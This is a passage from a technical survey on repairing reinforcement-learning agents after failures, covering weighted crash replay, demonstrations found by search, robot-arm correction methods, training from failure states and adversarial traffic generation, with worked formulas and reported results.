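Extra weight can also distort the agent's estimates of risk. Suppose an action leads to a stumble one time in 20, by chance. If each stumble has a weight of 10 and each good outcome a weight of 1, stumbles make up 10 of every 29 samples, so a 5% risk looks like a 34% risk. The agent may then give up a good action. The effect is weaker in simulators with little randomness.

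Kang and colleagues cite prioritized experience replay as a precedent for their weighting. That method draws a transition more often when the critic predicts it badly, and less often as the predictions improve. It also shrinks the updates from transitions it draws more often, to limit the distortion that uneven sampling causes. A fixed weight of 10 keeps emphasizing a crash even after the critic has learned all it can from it. Correcting the distortion completely would cancel the extra emphasis on crashes, so the engineer has to accept some distortion.

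### Why on-policy algorithms need new episodes

Proximal Policy Optimization, the on-policy algorithm behind the CARLA agent, discards each batch of episodes after a few updates. Each update depends on two quantities: the advantage A, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state, and a ratio of probabilities:

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

A is negative for a bad action, so training lowers ρ. To prevent large policy changes based on old data, the algorithm stops learning from that action once ρ falls below a limit, usually 0.8. A recorded crash can therefore make the bad action about a fifth less likely, and after that it has no direct effect. Removing the limit would not solve this, because A was estimated for the policy that made the recording, and the estimate becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

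The recordings are of little use for training an on-policy agent. The agent under test produced them, so they match its policy at the first update, but they would be out of date long before the 50,000th. An engineer can still run new training episodes from the list of start situations.

### Choosing the mixture, learning rate and stopping point

It is easier to choose the share of crash samples first and work out the weight from it. If crashes fill a fraction f of the buffer and should supply a fraction p of the samples, the weight is

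w = p(1 − f) / (f(1 − p))

For a buffer with 10% crash transitions, a weight of 3 gives a crash share of 25%, a weight of 9 gives 50%, and a weight of 27 gives 75%. Kang and colleagues tested only one mixture, so their results do not show whether 53% is a good choice. A cautious engineer could start at 25% and raise the share if the repair has too little effect.

Over several rounds of repair, new crashes must share space with old ones. If five rounds share the 10,000 places for crashes equally, each gets 2,000. Dropping the old crashes would make room, but the agent might start crashing in those situations again. To prevent this, *RoboCoEvo* (2026), which repairs robot policies in rounds, keeps the experience from every earlier round in the training data. Old transitions remain usable in off-policy training even if the agent no longer crashes there, because they still correctly record what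 the simulator did.

The learning rate and the number of updates together limit how much fine-tuning can change the network's weights. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, each update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. At a rate of 10⁻⁷, 50,000 updates can change a weight by up to about 0.005. This is small but real for a layer with 400 inputs, where weights often start between −0.05 and 0.05. Most weights will change less because successive updates partly cancel. The separate ACAS Xu repair in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* used Adam at 10⁻⁴, which could produce the same change in 50 updates. A low learning rate protects what the agent already does well but may not fix the fault.

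To decide when to stop, the engineer can save a copy of the agent every 5,000 updates and test each copy on three sets of situations: the crashes it trained on, similar crashes kept out of training, and new random starts. The random set has to be large because, at a failure rate of 1.6%, 1,000 terrains produce about 16 falls, give or take 4, which is too imprecise to distinguish a modest improvement from chance. With 10,000 terrains, the count is about 160, give or take 13. Random testing in Kang and colleagues' study ran about ten walker episodes a second, so 10,000 would take about 16 minutes. The final evaluation needs different terrains, because luck probably helped the copy that scored best on the first set.

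The three sets also help to identify what went wrong.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent still fails on the crashes it trained on | The weights moved too little, or the buffer contains no better action | Raise the learning rate, or add successful runs from the same starts |
| It passes those crashes but fails on similar ones | It has memorised a few recordings | Add more distinct crashes, or stop earlier |
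| It fails more often on random starts | Catastrophic forgetting | Lower the crash weight, or add recent normal episodes |
| It crashes less but earns less reward | It has become too cautious | Lower the crash weight, or add successful runs |
| The critic's estimates rise while the actual reward falls | The critic overrates untried actions | Stop earlier, or collect new episodes |

The fourth symptom is easy to miss on the walker because Kang and colleagues' test counts only falls, so a walker that learned to stand still would always pass. Recording the distance covered would expose this. Their MountainCar and CARLA tests avoid this problem because they also count failing to reach the goal in time as a crash.

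## Repairing a policy with demonstrations of safe behaviour

A recorded crash shows what the agent did wrong but not what it should have done, and labelling the right action by hand is slow. A search program can often find the right action by trying actions in the simulator until a sequence gets past the danger. The engineer then trains the agent on that sequence as a demonstration of safe behaviour. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* tests this method on agents that play Super Mario Bros. and agents that cross rooms with lava on the floor.

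*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) took its corrections from a safety controller, a separate program that overrides the learned policy's unsafe actions. The engineer runs the policy and controller together, trains the policy on the resulting safe episodes, and repeats until the controller no longer intervenes. This method requires a reliable safety controller, whereas search needs only a simulator.

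### Searching for one safe run

The method starts with a depth-first search, which *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) had already used to test agents. The search follows one sequence of actions until Mario dies, then goes back to the last state with an untried action and continues from there. It also turns back at states it has already visited, to avoid going in circles. With only two actions allowed, running right and jumping, it took between 8 seconds and two and a half minutes to find a way to the end of each of the first four levels.

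In an environment with randomness, a single try doesn't show everything an action can lead to, so the search repeats each action. If the rarest outcome has probability p, the number of repetitions needed to see it with confidence c is

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

With c = 0.9, n is 22 for p = 0.1 and about 230 for p = 0.01. The search needs n samples for every action in every state it visits.

The failed branches are also useful because they show which states are dangerous. A bad state is one from which every policy is certain to fail. A boundary state is not bad itself, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state, so the agent can commit a fault there.

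Suppose the search goes from s₀ to s₁ and on to s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅, which lead only to failure. It returns to s₁, takes a different action, and passes through s₆ to s₇. It then tries s₈ and s₉, which are also dead ends, so it returns to s₇ and reaches the goal at s₁₀. The successful run is s₀, s₁, s₆, s₇, s₁₀, and its boundary states are s₁ and s₇, the states the search backtracked to.

Some of these dead ends may not be truly bad, since Mario might escape with an action that the search wasn't allowed to use. But the successful run passes through every boundary state, so each one is survivable. Crashes found by a fuzzer need a separate check that the agent could have avoided them.

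### Testing the agent at the boundary states

To test an agent, the program replays the successful run up to a boundary state and then lets the agent act for a fixed number of steps. The agent fails if it dies within those steps. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues kept the tests short enough that the agent doesn't reach the next boundary state, so each test covers one danger. They also replaced 1% of the agent's actions with random ones, which makes agents that pass very close to a danger fail more often.

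This gave 31 tests for level 3, which is full of pits, and 16 for level 4. Each level's tests all lie along one route. An agent that takes a different route, or gets into trouble between boundary states, may fail in places the tests don't cover.

### Producing more demonstrations

A single successful run is a poor training set, because an agent that strays slightly from it has nothing to copy. A genetic algorithm therefore produces variations:

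1. It starts from the successful run's list of actions.
2. It creates 100 new lists by inserting, replacing, removing or adding actions, or by joining the beginning of one list to the end of another.
3. It plays each list in the simulator and scores it by the reward earned and the number of new states reached.
4. It builds the next 100 lists from the current ones, favouring those with high scores, and repeats this for 50 generations.

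Every run that completes the level becomes a demonstration. The paper calls this search fuzzing, but it mutates the actions instead of the start situation and looks for successes instead of crashes. It used 5,000 episodes and took between 50 minutes and two hours per level.

One author also played 50 successful runs of each level by hand. Agents trained from scratch with these runs did slightly better on three levels than agents trained with the automatic demonstrations, and learned faster on the fourth. The automatic demonstrations were therefore close in quality to the human ones, although this comparison did not involve repair.

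### Retraining on the demonstrations

The repair itself takes six steps:

1. List the boundary states where the agent failed its tests.
2. Go through every step of every demonstration and keep those within a set distance of a listed state.
3. Put these steps in a demonstration buffer, and fill an ordinary replay buffer with 20,000 transitions from the unrepaired agent.
4. Make 200,000 updates from the two buffers, raising the share of demonstration steps linearly from 0 to one half.
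5. Train for another 5,000 episodes, still drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations.
6. Run all the tests again. If any fail, add those boundary states to the list and repeat.

For Mario, distance is measured by horizontal position in the level. The limit is the length of a test multiplied by the average distance Mario covers per step, so the selection includes both the approach to the danger and the way past it. This measure is crude because it ignores height. If Mario jumps high over a pit in one demonstration and stands at its edge in another, both count as being in the same place.

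In step 4, the share of demonstration data in each batch rises linearly from zero to half, and at update i of N it is 0.5 × i/N. Of the 32 transitions in a batch, 4 come from demonstrations after 50,000 updates, 8 after 100,000 and 16 at the end. The gradual increase is meant to keep the training data from shifting abruptly, but Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues did not compare it with a constant share. The weighted replay that Kang and colleagues used, by contrast, starts with 53% crash data at the first update.

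The agents use Q-learning, so they have no separate policy network. In each state they choose the action with the highest estimated value Q(s, a). To make the agent copy a demonstration, training has to raise the value of the demonstrated action a\* above the others. A margin loss does this, usually in the form

J = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a\*)

Here m(a) is 0 for the demonstrated action and a fixed positive margin for every other action. Suppose the demonstrated action is jumping, but the agent values running at 2.0 and jumping at 1.9. With a margin of 0.8, the loss is (2.0 + 0.8) − 1.9 = 0.9. The loss reaches zero only when the agent values jumping at least 0.8 more than running.

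This loss had a weight of 1 in ordinary training from demonstrations, but the repair used a weight of 0.1 so that the policy would change less.

### Results on Super Mario Bros.

The experiment started with an agent that had trained for 15,000 episodes on one level, and compared two ways of using 15,000 more. One continued ordinary training. The other spent 5,000 episodes on the genetic algorithm and 5,000 on each of two repairs. Each option had five runs, all from the same starting agent, so the results don't show how well the method works on other agents. The budgets are equal in episodes but not in computation, because each repair also made at least 200,000 updates on stored data.

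On level 3, the original agent played badly, and further ordinary training improved neither its reward nor its safety. The first repair brought test failures close to zero, but the reward stayed low because the agent kept dying at a point that no test covered. The second repair added demonstrations from around this point, which was identified from episode lengths. It also raised the margin loss weight to 1 and the number of updates to 500,000.

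After this second repair, the agent earned more reward than one trained with demonstrations from the start, and it still failed few tests. The repair made all three changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The remaining problem had shown up in the agent's low reward, not in the safety tests.

On level 4, the original agent already earned a good reward but failed some tests. Further ordinary training made it less safe, even though deaths were penalised. The penalty may have been too small, since one death cancelled the reward for only 25 units of forward movement. Dying also ends the episode and so forfeits later rewards, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward 50 steps away counts for only 8% of its value.

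The first repair on level 4 also made the agent less safe overall. It fixed most of the failures on the list, but the agent began to fail tests it had passed before. The paper links these regression faults to how much the policy had changed. The second repair used both the old and the new failures and fixed most of them. One test still failed in three of the five runs.

An engineer who reran only the failed tests after the first repair would have concluded that it worked. Even the full set of tests covers only 16 places, so measuring regression also requires random tests.

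### Results in the lava gridworld

The other repair experiment used a grid of three rooms with doors and lava, where the agent sees an image of the grid and must reach a goal square. After repair, the agent failed in 0.62% of tests and reached the goal in fewer steps. Further ordinary training did not reduce the failures, and its results varied widely.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's text and bar chart disagree about the original agent's failing share. The text reports 0.16, but the chart's vertical axis ends at 0.03. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point. If the true share was 0.016, the repair removed 61% of the failures, not 96%. Anyone can check this against the raw results, which are public at the location given in ICSE's *Artifact for Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024). The paper reports that the improvement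 is statistically significant at the 1% level.

### Why this search would not work for the walker

Depth-first search is practical for Mario because there are only two actions to try, but the walker's four motors allow far too many combinations of speeds to search this way.

A Mario level is also the same every time, so one successful run provides demonstrations for every repair on that level. Each walker crash has its own terrain and would need its own search, so the second policy's successful runs from the avoidability check are a more practical source. Robot arms have the same problem with continuous movements, and in 2026 several research groups tried other ways of supplying the correct behaviour.

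### Who corrects a robot arm

Most of this work repairs vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models usually learn by copying demonstrations instead of from rewards, so a corrected run can be added directly to their training data.

In *Agentic-Teacher*, the corrections come from a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. The robot first attempts each task 50 times in simulation. The coding agent then searches the failed attempts for the moment when things went wrong, which may come well before the visible failure. For example, the robot may drop an object because of a bad grasp earlier. The agent restores the simulator to that moment and writes a program that finishes the task from there, revising it until it works. The successful runs are added to the training data.

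| Tasks | Success before | After training on the robot's own successes | After adding corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 79.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| MetaWorld-10 | 80.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Three RoboCasa tasks | 0% | not possible | 30.0% |

These figures come from 50 new trials per task, without the coding agent's help. The third column is the kind of control that the hand-labelled repairs of ACAS Xu lacked. Compared with that control, the corrections seem to account for about three quarters of the gain on LIBERO-10 and half of it on MetaWorld-10, with the rest coming from extra training on things the robot could already do. On RoboCasa there were no successes to train on, so only corrections could be used.

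*FAR* uses no outside teacher. After a failed attempt, the arm returns to its starting pose, but the objects stay where they are. A critic identifies the actions after which the estimated value fell most. The policy then proposes 64 alternatives to each, and the critic picks the best eight from those that differ enough from the failed action. Ten quick updates train the policy to prefer these, and it tries again, up to five attempts in total. Successful retries can later serve as training data for a lasting repair.

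The average gain over the original policy was 17.6 percentage points in simulation, but the original policy had only one attempt. Letting it retry without learning gained 12.4 points, so learning from the failures added about 5 points.

The researchers also tried removing the alternatives, so that the policy learned only what to avoid. In the six settings tested, success fell from 74.9% with the full method to 61.3%, below the 68.3% achieved by retrying without learning. This is direct evidence that the agent needs an example of what to do instead.

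People still provide some of the corrections. In *Mulligan* (2026), a human operator records new demonstrations from the same starting situations in which the robot failed its last evaluation, beginning with the failures that happened earliest in the task. *CARE* (2026) gets corrections from a motion planner in simulation and from human operators on real robots. In *Recova* (2026), a coding agent develops recoveries in a simulated copy of the scene and asks for a human demonstration if none of them is suitable. On real robots, fine-tuning on successful runs and human demonstrations raised the success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding separate recovery skills raised it to 87.5%.

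### Failures from ordinary trials and from automated search

*Agentic-Teacher*, *FAR*, *Mulligan* and *CARE* all took their failures from ordinary trials, not from a fuzzer. That makes sense for robots that fail at a fifth or more of their tasks, because 50 trials will produce plenty of failures. Ordinary trials work less well for finding rare failures, since a failure that occurs in 1% of trials has only a 39% chance of appearing in 50.

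*CARE* partly makes up for this by fitting a probability distribution to the failures from 100 trials and sampling new failure states from it. The samples provide more examples of known types of failure, but are unlikely to include a type that never appeared in the trials.

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used automated search to gradually deform objects until a robot that handled the originals well began to fail. They then repaired the policy by reinforcement learning on the deformed objects, without demonstrations. Success at inserting a plug rose from 25% to 87.8% on one deformed shape and from 45% to 93.8% on another.

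They tested each repaired policy on the shape it had trained on, so these figures don't show whether it could handle other deformations. In one of the two simulated repairs, performance on the original plug fell from 96% to 87.5%, although they describe it as preserved.

The robot studies therefore give separate evidence that search can find failures that ordinary trials miss and that demonstrations can correct known failures. They don't show how well demonstrations would correct the rarer failures that a fuzzer finds.

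### What makes a correction useful

A correction that works in the simulator can still be bad training data. *Agentic-Teacher* reports that a robot trained on the coding agent's unprocessed runs succeeded in 0% of trials. The runs were so smooth and repetitive that they showed the robot little about what to do after drifting slightly off course. Adding small random disturbances to the movements, while the program kept correcting for them, raised success to 81%. Removing frames in which the robot barely moved raised it to 89%, and discarding runs very unlike the robot's usual movements raised it to 95%.

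*RoboCoEvo* reports the opposite problem. It groups similar failures and has a coding agent write one recovery program for each group, which must work in at least 70% of held-out cases. The researchers compared this with writing a separate correction for every failure, using a household task in which a robot picks up rubbish and adding about the same amount of data with both methods. The score is the average share of the task's goals that the robot met.

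| Added training data | Score | Episodes completed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 17 |
| Successful runs only | 0.64 | 14 |
| A separate correction for each failure | 0.27 | 8 |
| One shared program per group | 0.76 | 20 |
| Shared programs, plus altered copies of the failure states | 0.84 | 23 |

With only 40 episodes, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the drop to 8 is harder to explain that way. The researchers attribute the drop to inconsistency between the separate corrections. A robot with a movable base and a jointed arm can reach the same object in many ways, and the corrections used different ones.

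The two results are compatible if it helps to demonstrate varied situations but hurts to vary the response to them. The random disturbances in *Agentic-Teacher* and the altered failure states in *RoboCoEvo* both put the robot in new positions while the same program decides what to do. The genetic algorithm for Mario doesn't keep responses consistent in this way, because it rewards new states however the run reaches them. If Mario jumps early in one demonstration and runs on from the same spot in another, the margin loss pushes the agent towards both actions. Keeping only one style of solution near each boundary state might help, though nobody has tested this on the Mario agents.

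Corrections also go out of date. In *RoboCoEvo*, the programs that recognise each type of failure correctly identified at least 94% of the original policy's failures. After one round of repair, they identified only 54% to 72%, because the repaired policy failed in different ways. Once the coding agent had revised them, they again identified at least 93%. A second round of repair with the revised programs raised success from 90% to 93% on one set of tasks and from 88% to 91% on another, compared with 79% on both before any repair.

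## Starting training episodes from states where the agent failed

An engineer can also start some training episodes in situations where the agent fails. The agent then tries different actions there and learns from the ordinary reward which of them work, so nobody has to label actions, write a recovery program or train a second policy.

The agent also gets far more practice in situations where it fails. In 1,000 ordinary episodes, a walker with a failure rate of 1.6% meets about 16 terrains where it fails. If half of the episodes start on recorded crash terrains instead, it meets about 500. The method also suits on-policy algorithms, which can learn little from recorded episodes, because the agent generates new episodes from these starting points.

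An episode has to start before the fault, though. If the walker that misplaced a foot at step 150 starts from step 170, it will fall whatever it does, so it can't learn how to avoid falling. If it starts from the beginning of the terrain, it first spends 149 steps on walking that it can already do. Step 140 would be a better choice, but only some simulators can save an episode partway through and resume it later.

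### Testing the agent while it trains

Eniser and colleagues built this idea into training from scratch. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Before training, a fuzzer creates a fixed pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs of situations, in which one situation is an easier version of the other.
2. Training begins as usual. After every 2% of the training iterations, the algorithm tests the current policy on the whole pool.
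3. Whenever the policy earns less reward in the easier situation than in the harder one, the easier situation goes on a list of weaknesses.
4. Each new training episode starts from a random entry on this list with probability p\*, and from an ordinary start otherwise.
5. The training algorithm updates the policy from the episode, and p\* is recalculated.

The list is a multiset, so the same situation can appear on it more than once, and the agent gets the most practice on the situations it fails most often. Testing runs for 50 rounds, and a situation the agent fails in 20 of them has 20 entries, which makes it 20 times as likely to be chosen as one it failed once.

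The algorithm never removes an entry. A situation that the agent failed in rounds 1 to 20 and has passed since still has 20 entries at the end of training, while one that it began to fail in round 46 has only five. The old entries may help prevent forgetting, but they also leave less practice for new weaknesses. A simple alternative would be to count only the last ten rounds.

The probability of starting from a weakness depends on how steady the agent's recent rewards are:

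p\* = α(1 − Δ)

The engineer chooses α, the maximum value of p\*. Δ is the average size of the change between consecutive rewards after dividing them all by the largest. Suppose the last three episodes earned 200, 210 and 190. Dividing by 210 gives 0.952, 1 and 0.905. The changes are 0.048 and 0.095, so Δ ≈ 0.071. With α = 0.5, p\* ≈ 0.46, so slightly under half of the next episodes start from weaknesses. If the rewards begin to swing, p\* falls and more episodes begin from ordinary starts.

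The formula has two drawbacks. Rewards of 20, 21 and 19 give the same p\* as 200, 210 and 190, so an agent that is steadily bad gets as much practice on weaknesses as one that is steadily good. Negative rewards can also push p\* below zero, so a programmer has to set a minimum of 0. For example, rewards of −100, 50 and −100 give a Δ of 3 and a p\* of −1.

### Results on six tasks

Eniser and colleagues compared this method with standard training on six tasks, with five runs of each. They used Proximal Policy Optimization for five tasks and deep Q-learning for the sixth, Go To Object. To avoid comparing a good policy with a poor one, they sorted the policies tested during training into groups with similar rewards and compared the number of weaknesses within each group.

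| Task | Pairs in pool | Weaknesses compared with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 1,000 | Fewer at all reward levels |
| Highway driving | 1,000 | Substantially fewer across reward levels |
| Go To Object (a gridworld) | 500 | Fewer at the two highest reward levels, mixed below |
| Dynamic Obstacle (a gridworld) | 500 | Slightly fewer at all reward levels |
| Driving through an intersection | 500 | Fewer at some reward levels, more at one |
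| Two-legged walker | 1,000 | Fewer at rewards of 230 to 250, similar elsewhere |

They count the first two results as clearly positive, the next two as mildly positive and the last two as mixed. Five runs with 50 tests each give up to 250 policies per method on each task, but policies from the same run have much in common, so the evidence is closer to five independent observations than to 250. They separately report that the new method produced high-reward policies somewhat less often, a small drawback that doesn't show when results are grouped by reward.

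Eniser and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weaker results. On a hard task such as the walker, which is the only one of the six with continuous actions, training on weaknesses can quickly make the policy forget how to handle ordinary starts. It then has to relearn them, and training goes back and forth without much progress. On a task with few weaknesses, such as Go To Object, the agent may overfit to the few it has. They lowered α to 0.35 for that task because higher values could reduce the reward from ordinary starts. Both explanations are plausible, but they did not test either one separately.

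### Counting failures in the pool used for training

The weaknesses counted in these results come from the same pool that supplied the extra starting states, and Eniser and colleagues describe no held-out pool. Their results therefore show that the agent improved on situations it had practised, which standard training never used as starting states. They don't show whether the agent has fewer weaknesses elsewhere, because the count would fall just as far if it had only memorised what to do in a few hundred situations.

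The count can also fall because the agent gets worse in the harder situation of a pair, since the pair then stops counting as a weakness. Comparing policies with similar rewards makes this less likely, but those rewards come from ordinary starts, not from the harder situations in the pool.

Holding some pairs out of training would solve the first problem. An engineer could create 1,500 pairs, use 1,000 to supply starting states for training, and use the other 500 only for counting weaknesses. If weaknesses fell by 40% in the first group and 35% in the second, most of the improvement would carry over to new situations, whereas a fall of only 5% in the second group would mean that most of it was memorisation. The extra pairs would require 50% more testing.

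### Evaluation stages

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) describes a method that measures how often the agent succeeds from each part of the start area, instead of keeping a list of failures. Its main test is Racetrack, a game in which a car must reach a goal line on a grid without hitting a wall. After 10,000 ordinary episodes, training pauses and the program runs the policy repeatedly from every free cell of the map. It then trains for another 10,000 episodes, with more starts in cells where the agent succeeded less often, and repeats this ten times.

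If E(J) is the agent's score from region J, scaled from 0 to 1, and β(J) is how often episodes would normally start there, the new probability of starting in J is proportional to

(1 − E(J) + 0.2) × β(J)

If the agent succeeds 90% of the time in one region and 40% in another, equally common one, their weights are 0.3 and 0.8 (the failure rate plus 0.2), so 27% of the starts go to the first and 73% to the second. Because of the added 0.2, the agent still practices in regions it has mastered, which made training more stable and reduced forgetting.

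The method reduced the variance in reward between start cells by up to about 40%, so the agent had fewer places where it did much worse than average. That figure comes from the best of several training runs, and a typical run may reduce the variance less. The method also needs many possible start states, because it works by reweighting them.

Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, removed that restriction. Their method, RARE, saves states the agent reaches during training and later restarts episodes from them. It keeps states that look unfamiliar or for which the critic's predictions were poor, then discards some so that the rest are varied.

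RARE also replaces the failure rate with an estimate of regret, the gap between the best score seen from similar states and the agent's current score. Suppose the agent succeeds 45% of the time from state A, where the best score so far is 50%, and 60% of the time from state B, where the best is 95%. State A has the higher failure rate (55% against 40%), but ranking by regret favours state B because the agent has more room to improve there (35 points against 5).

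On a map with a narrow passage where even a good driver often crashes, the version without regret spent too much training there, and adding regret significantly improved the results. Regret therefore partly serves the same purpose as checking which of the crashes found by a fuzzer were avoidable.

On one Racetrack map, agents trained with RARE reached the goal with an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore, which restarts from rarely visited states, and 0.50 for standard deep Q-learning. These averages exclude any agent that never reached the goal. On an easier map, RARE did about as well as the other methods.

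RARE also adjusts the share of ordinary starts differently from Eniser and colleagues, raising the weight on saved states from 0.2 to 0.8 as the agent's score from ordinary starts improves. An agent that keeps scoring poorly therefore continues training on the basic task, which the formula for p\* does not ensure.

Estimating the agent's success probability from one saved state to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence can take about 385 runs. For the 151 saved states on one map, that is up to about 58,000 runs per evaluation stage, compared with 10,000 training episodes between stages.

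In a bachelor's thesis, *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Scherer (2025) tested RARE on simulated robots with continuous movements. RARE mostly matched or beat standard training when the task was to drive in a circle, with five runs per setting. Results were mixed when the task was to drive to a goal past hazards, with only one run per setting. In one setting with rare rewards, RARE raised the average return from 1.30 to 5.58 but made the agent less safe, lowering the probability of surviving an episode from 0.85 to 0.36. Scherer attributes the standard agent's higher survival rate to the fact that it hardly moved.

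### Replaying hard levels

Prioritized level replay comes from research on video games in which a program generates each level, much as the walker's simulator generates each terrain. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) scores a level by how far the rewards in the agent's last attempt differed from the critic's predictions. A large difference suggests that the agent can still learn something from the level.

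The method ranks the levels by score and, in its simplest form, gives each a weight of 1 divided by its rank. With three levels, the probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18%. It mixes these with a second set of probabilities that favours levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, because their scores may be out of date:

P = (1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_age

Here ρ sets how much age matters. Weighting by age is another way to handle outdated failures, and it needs no separate tests because every training episode updates its level's score.

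Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 games and tested them on levels they had never played. Level replay significantly improved results on 10 games. Combined with a method that varies the images the agent sees, it raised the average test score by more than 76% over standard training. Unlike the weakness counts of Eniser and colleagues, these results show improvement in new situations. But they measure average performance and provide little evidence about rare crashes.

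A crash that happens every time can also get a low score. Once the critic accurately predicts a fall on a certain terrain, that terrain drops down the ranking. Jiang and colleagues see this as an advantage when an agent learns from scratch, because it postpones levels far beyond the agent's ability. In a repair, the agent could soon stop practising the crashes it most needs to fix.

Later scoring rules have similar problems. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) examines a common estimate of regret that compares the agent's current result with its best past result on the same level. The estimate is accurate only if the agent has already had a near-perfect attempt on that level. If it has always crashed there, its best result is a crash and the estimated regret is close to zero. RARE partly avoids this by using the best score from nearby states,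 or assuming a perfect score is possible if there are no nearby states.

Another rule, Sampling for Learnability, gives each level a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The table compares these weights with those from *DSMC Evaluation Stages* when the score is the success rate.

| Success rate | Evaluation stages: 1 − p + 0.2 | Learnability: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 0 |
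| 10% | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0 |

Evaluation stages favour the worst failures, including impossible ones. Learnability favours situations where the agent sometimes succeeds and ignores those it has never survived, whether or not survival is possible. In a simulator with little randomness, a finished policy tends to either always pass or always fail a given terrain, so nearly all terrains would have a learnability score of 0. An engineer could avoid this by measuring success while the agent takes some random actions, as it does in training.

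*PACE* (2026) scores a level by updating the policy on one attempt, measuring how much the weights change, and then discarding the update. This shows directly whether the level affects the policy, although a large change isn't always an improvement.

Some methods also create new levels. ACCEL makes small changes to levels it has just replayed, such as moving an object, and keeps the promising variants (*Beyond Fixed Tasks*, 2025). A fuzzer does much the same with its seeds. These changes give the agent variations on a failure instead of one fixed example to memorise.

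How much ordinary practice to keep is still an open question. In the original level replay, the agent also learns from new random levels. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes a later version in which the agent plays new levels only to score them and trains only on the replayed ones. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) shows that if training with a modified form of level replay reaches an equilibrium, the policy's largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Real training may never reach that point, and the guarantee doesn't rule out crashes. The forgetting that Eniser and colleagues describe is a good reason to keep ordinary starts when repairing an agent.

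### Generating dangerous traffic during training

Driving agents can train on new dangerous situations instead of a fixed list. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, start from recordings of real traffic and change the path of one other car so that it is likely to hit the agent. For each recording, a traffic model proposes 32 paths for that car. CAT compares them with the agent's last five drives through the same scene and picks the path with the highest score:

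score = P(path) × Σ P(drive) × 0.99ᵏ

The sum covers the drives on which the two cars would collide, and k is the time step of the collision. If all five drives are equally likely and we ignore the small discount for later collisions, a sudden lane change with probability 0.10 scores 0.04 if it would hit the agent on two of the five drives. A swerve across the road with probability 0.02 scores 0.02 if it would hit the agent on all five. CAT picks the lane change because it is both dangerous and reasonably realistic.

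Zhang and colleagues trained agents from scratch on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others. They compared CAT with ordinary training, training against attacks that follow hand-written rules, and training on a fixed set of dangerous scenes made beforehand.

| Training | Crashes in recorded traffic | Route completed in recorded traffic | Crashes in generated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
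| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% |
| Fixed dangerous scenes | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% |

The last column resembles self-fuzzer evaluation, because CAT generated both the training and the test traffic, although the test scenes were new. The first column is stronger evidence, because CAT did not alter that traffic. Crashes in it fell by about a third, with almost no loss of progress. Training against the rule-based attacks also prevented crashes, but the agent completed much less of its route, a sign that it had become too cautious.

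CAT also did better than the fixed set, which suggests that it helps to update the dangerous scenes as the agent changes. But updating wasn't the only difference, because Zhang and colleagues designed the fixed scenes to hit the human driver in the recording, not the agent. A fixed list of the agent's own crashes might have worked better.

This approach is practical because CAT needs only about 3.3 seconds per scene, while STRIVE, an earlier method, needs about 153. For 10,000 training episodes, that is roughly nine hours compared with almost 18 days. However, CAT only changes the behaviour of vehicles, so an agent trained with it gets no extra practice with pedestrians or cyclists.

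*SEAL* (2024) reports a test closer to cross-fuzzer evaluation. Agents trained on its scenarios had a success rate more than 20% higher than those trained with earlier methods, whether they were tested on its own scenarios, scenarios from other generators or dangerous situations from real traffic. *ChatScene* (2024) shows that generated scenarios can also help an already trained agent. Fine-tuning on them reduced collisions by a further 9% compared with the best earlier method.

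*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) addresses unavoidable crashes, which a generator can produce if it searches only for collisions. Every action in such a scene earns the same large penalty, so the agent may learn to drive too cautiously everywhere.

The AlignADV method uses a rule-based expert driver to train its scene generator to favor dangerous scenes that a driver can survive. The expert has much the same role as the validation policy in Kang and colleagues' check for avoidable crashes. A second model predicts how likely the current agent is to succeed in each scene, without running the simulator, so that training can focus on scenes that match the agent's ability. AlignADV needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods it was compared with, and produced agents that crashed less in both ordinary and dangerous traffic.

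### When to use this instead of a later repair

None of these experiments compares training from failure states with later repair when both use the same resources. The choice therefore depends mostly on what the engineer has available.

Starting episodes from failure states is most useful when the engineer plans to train the agent anyway, when the algorithm is on-policy, or when nobody can supply correct actions. It also suits agents whose failures keep changing, because regular testing can find new failures before training ends. Repairing the agent after training makes more sense if it already works well, it has only a few known failures, and good demonstrations are available.

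The agent must also be able to find a way out by trial and error. If escaping takes five particular actions in a row, each chosen from four options, random attempts succeed about once in 1,000 tries. A demonstration could make most of those attempts unnecessary. An agent that already gets four of the five actions right would also need far fewer.

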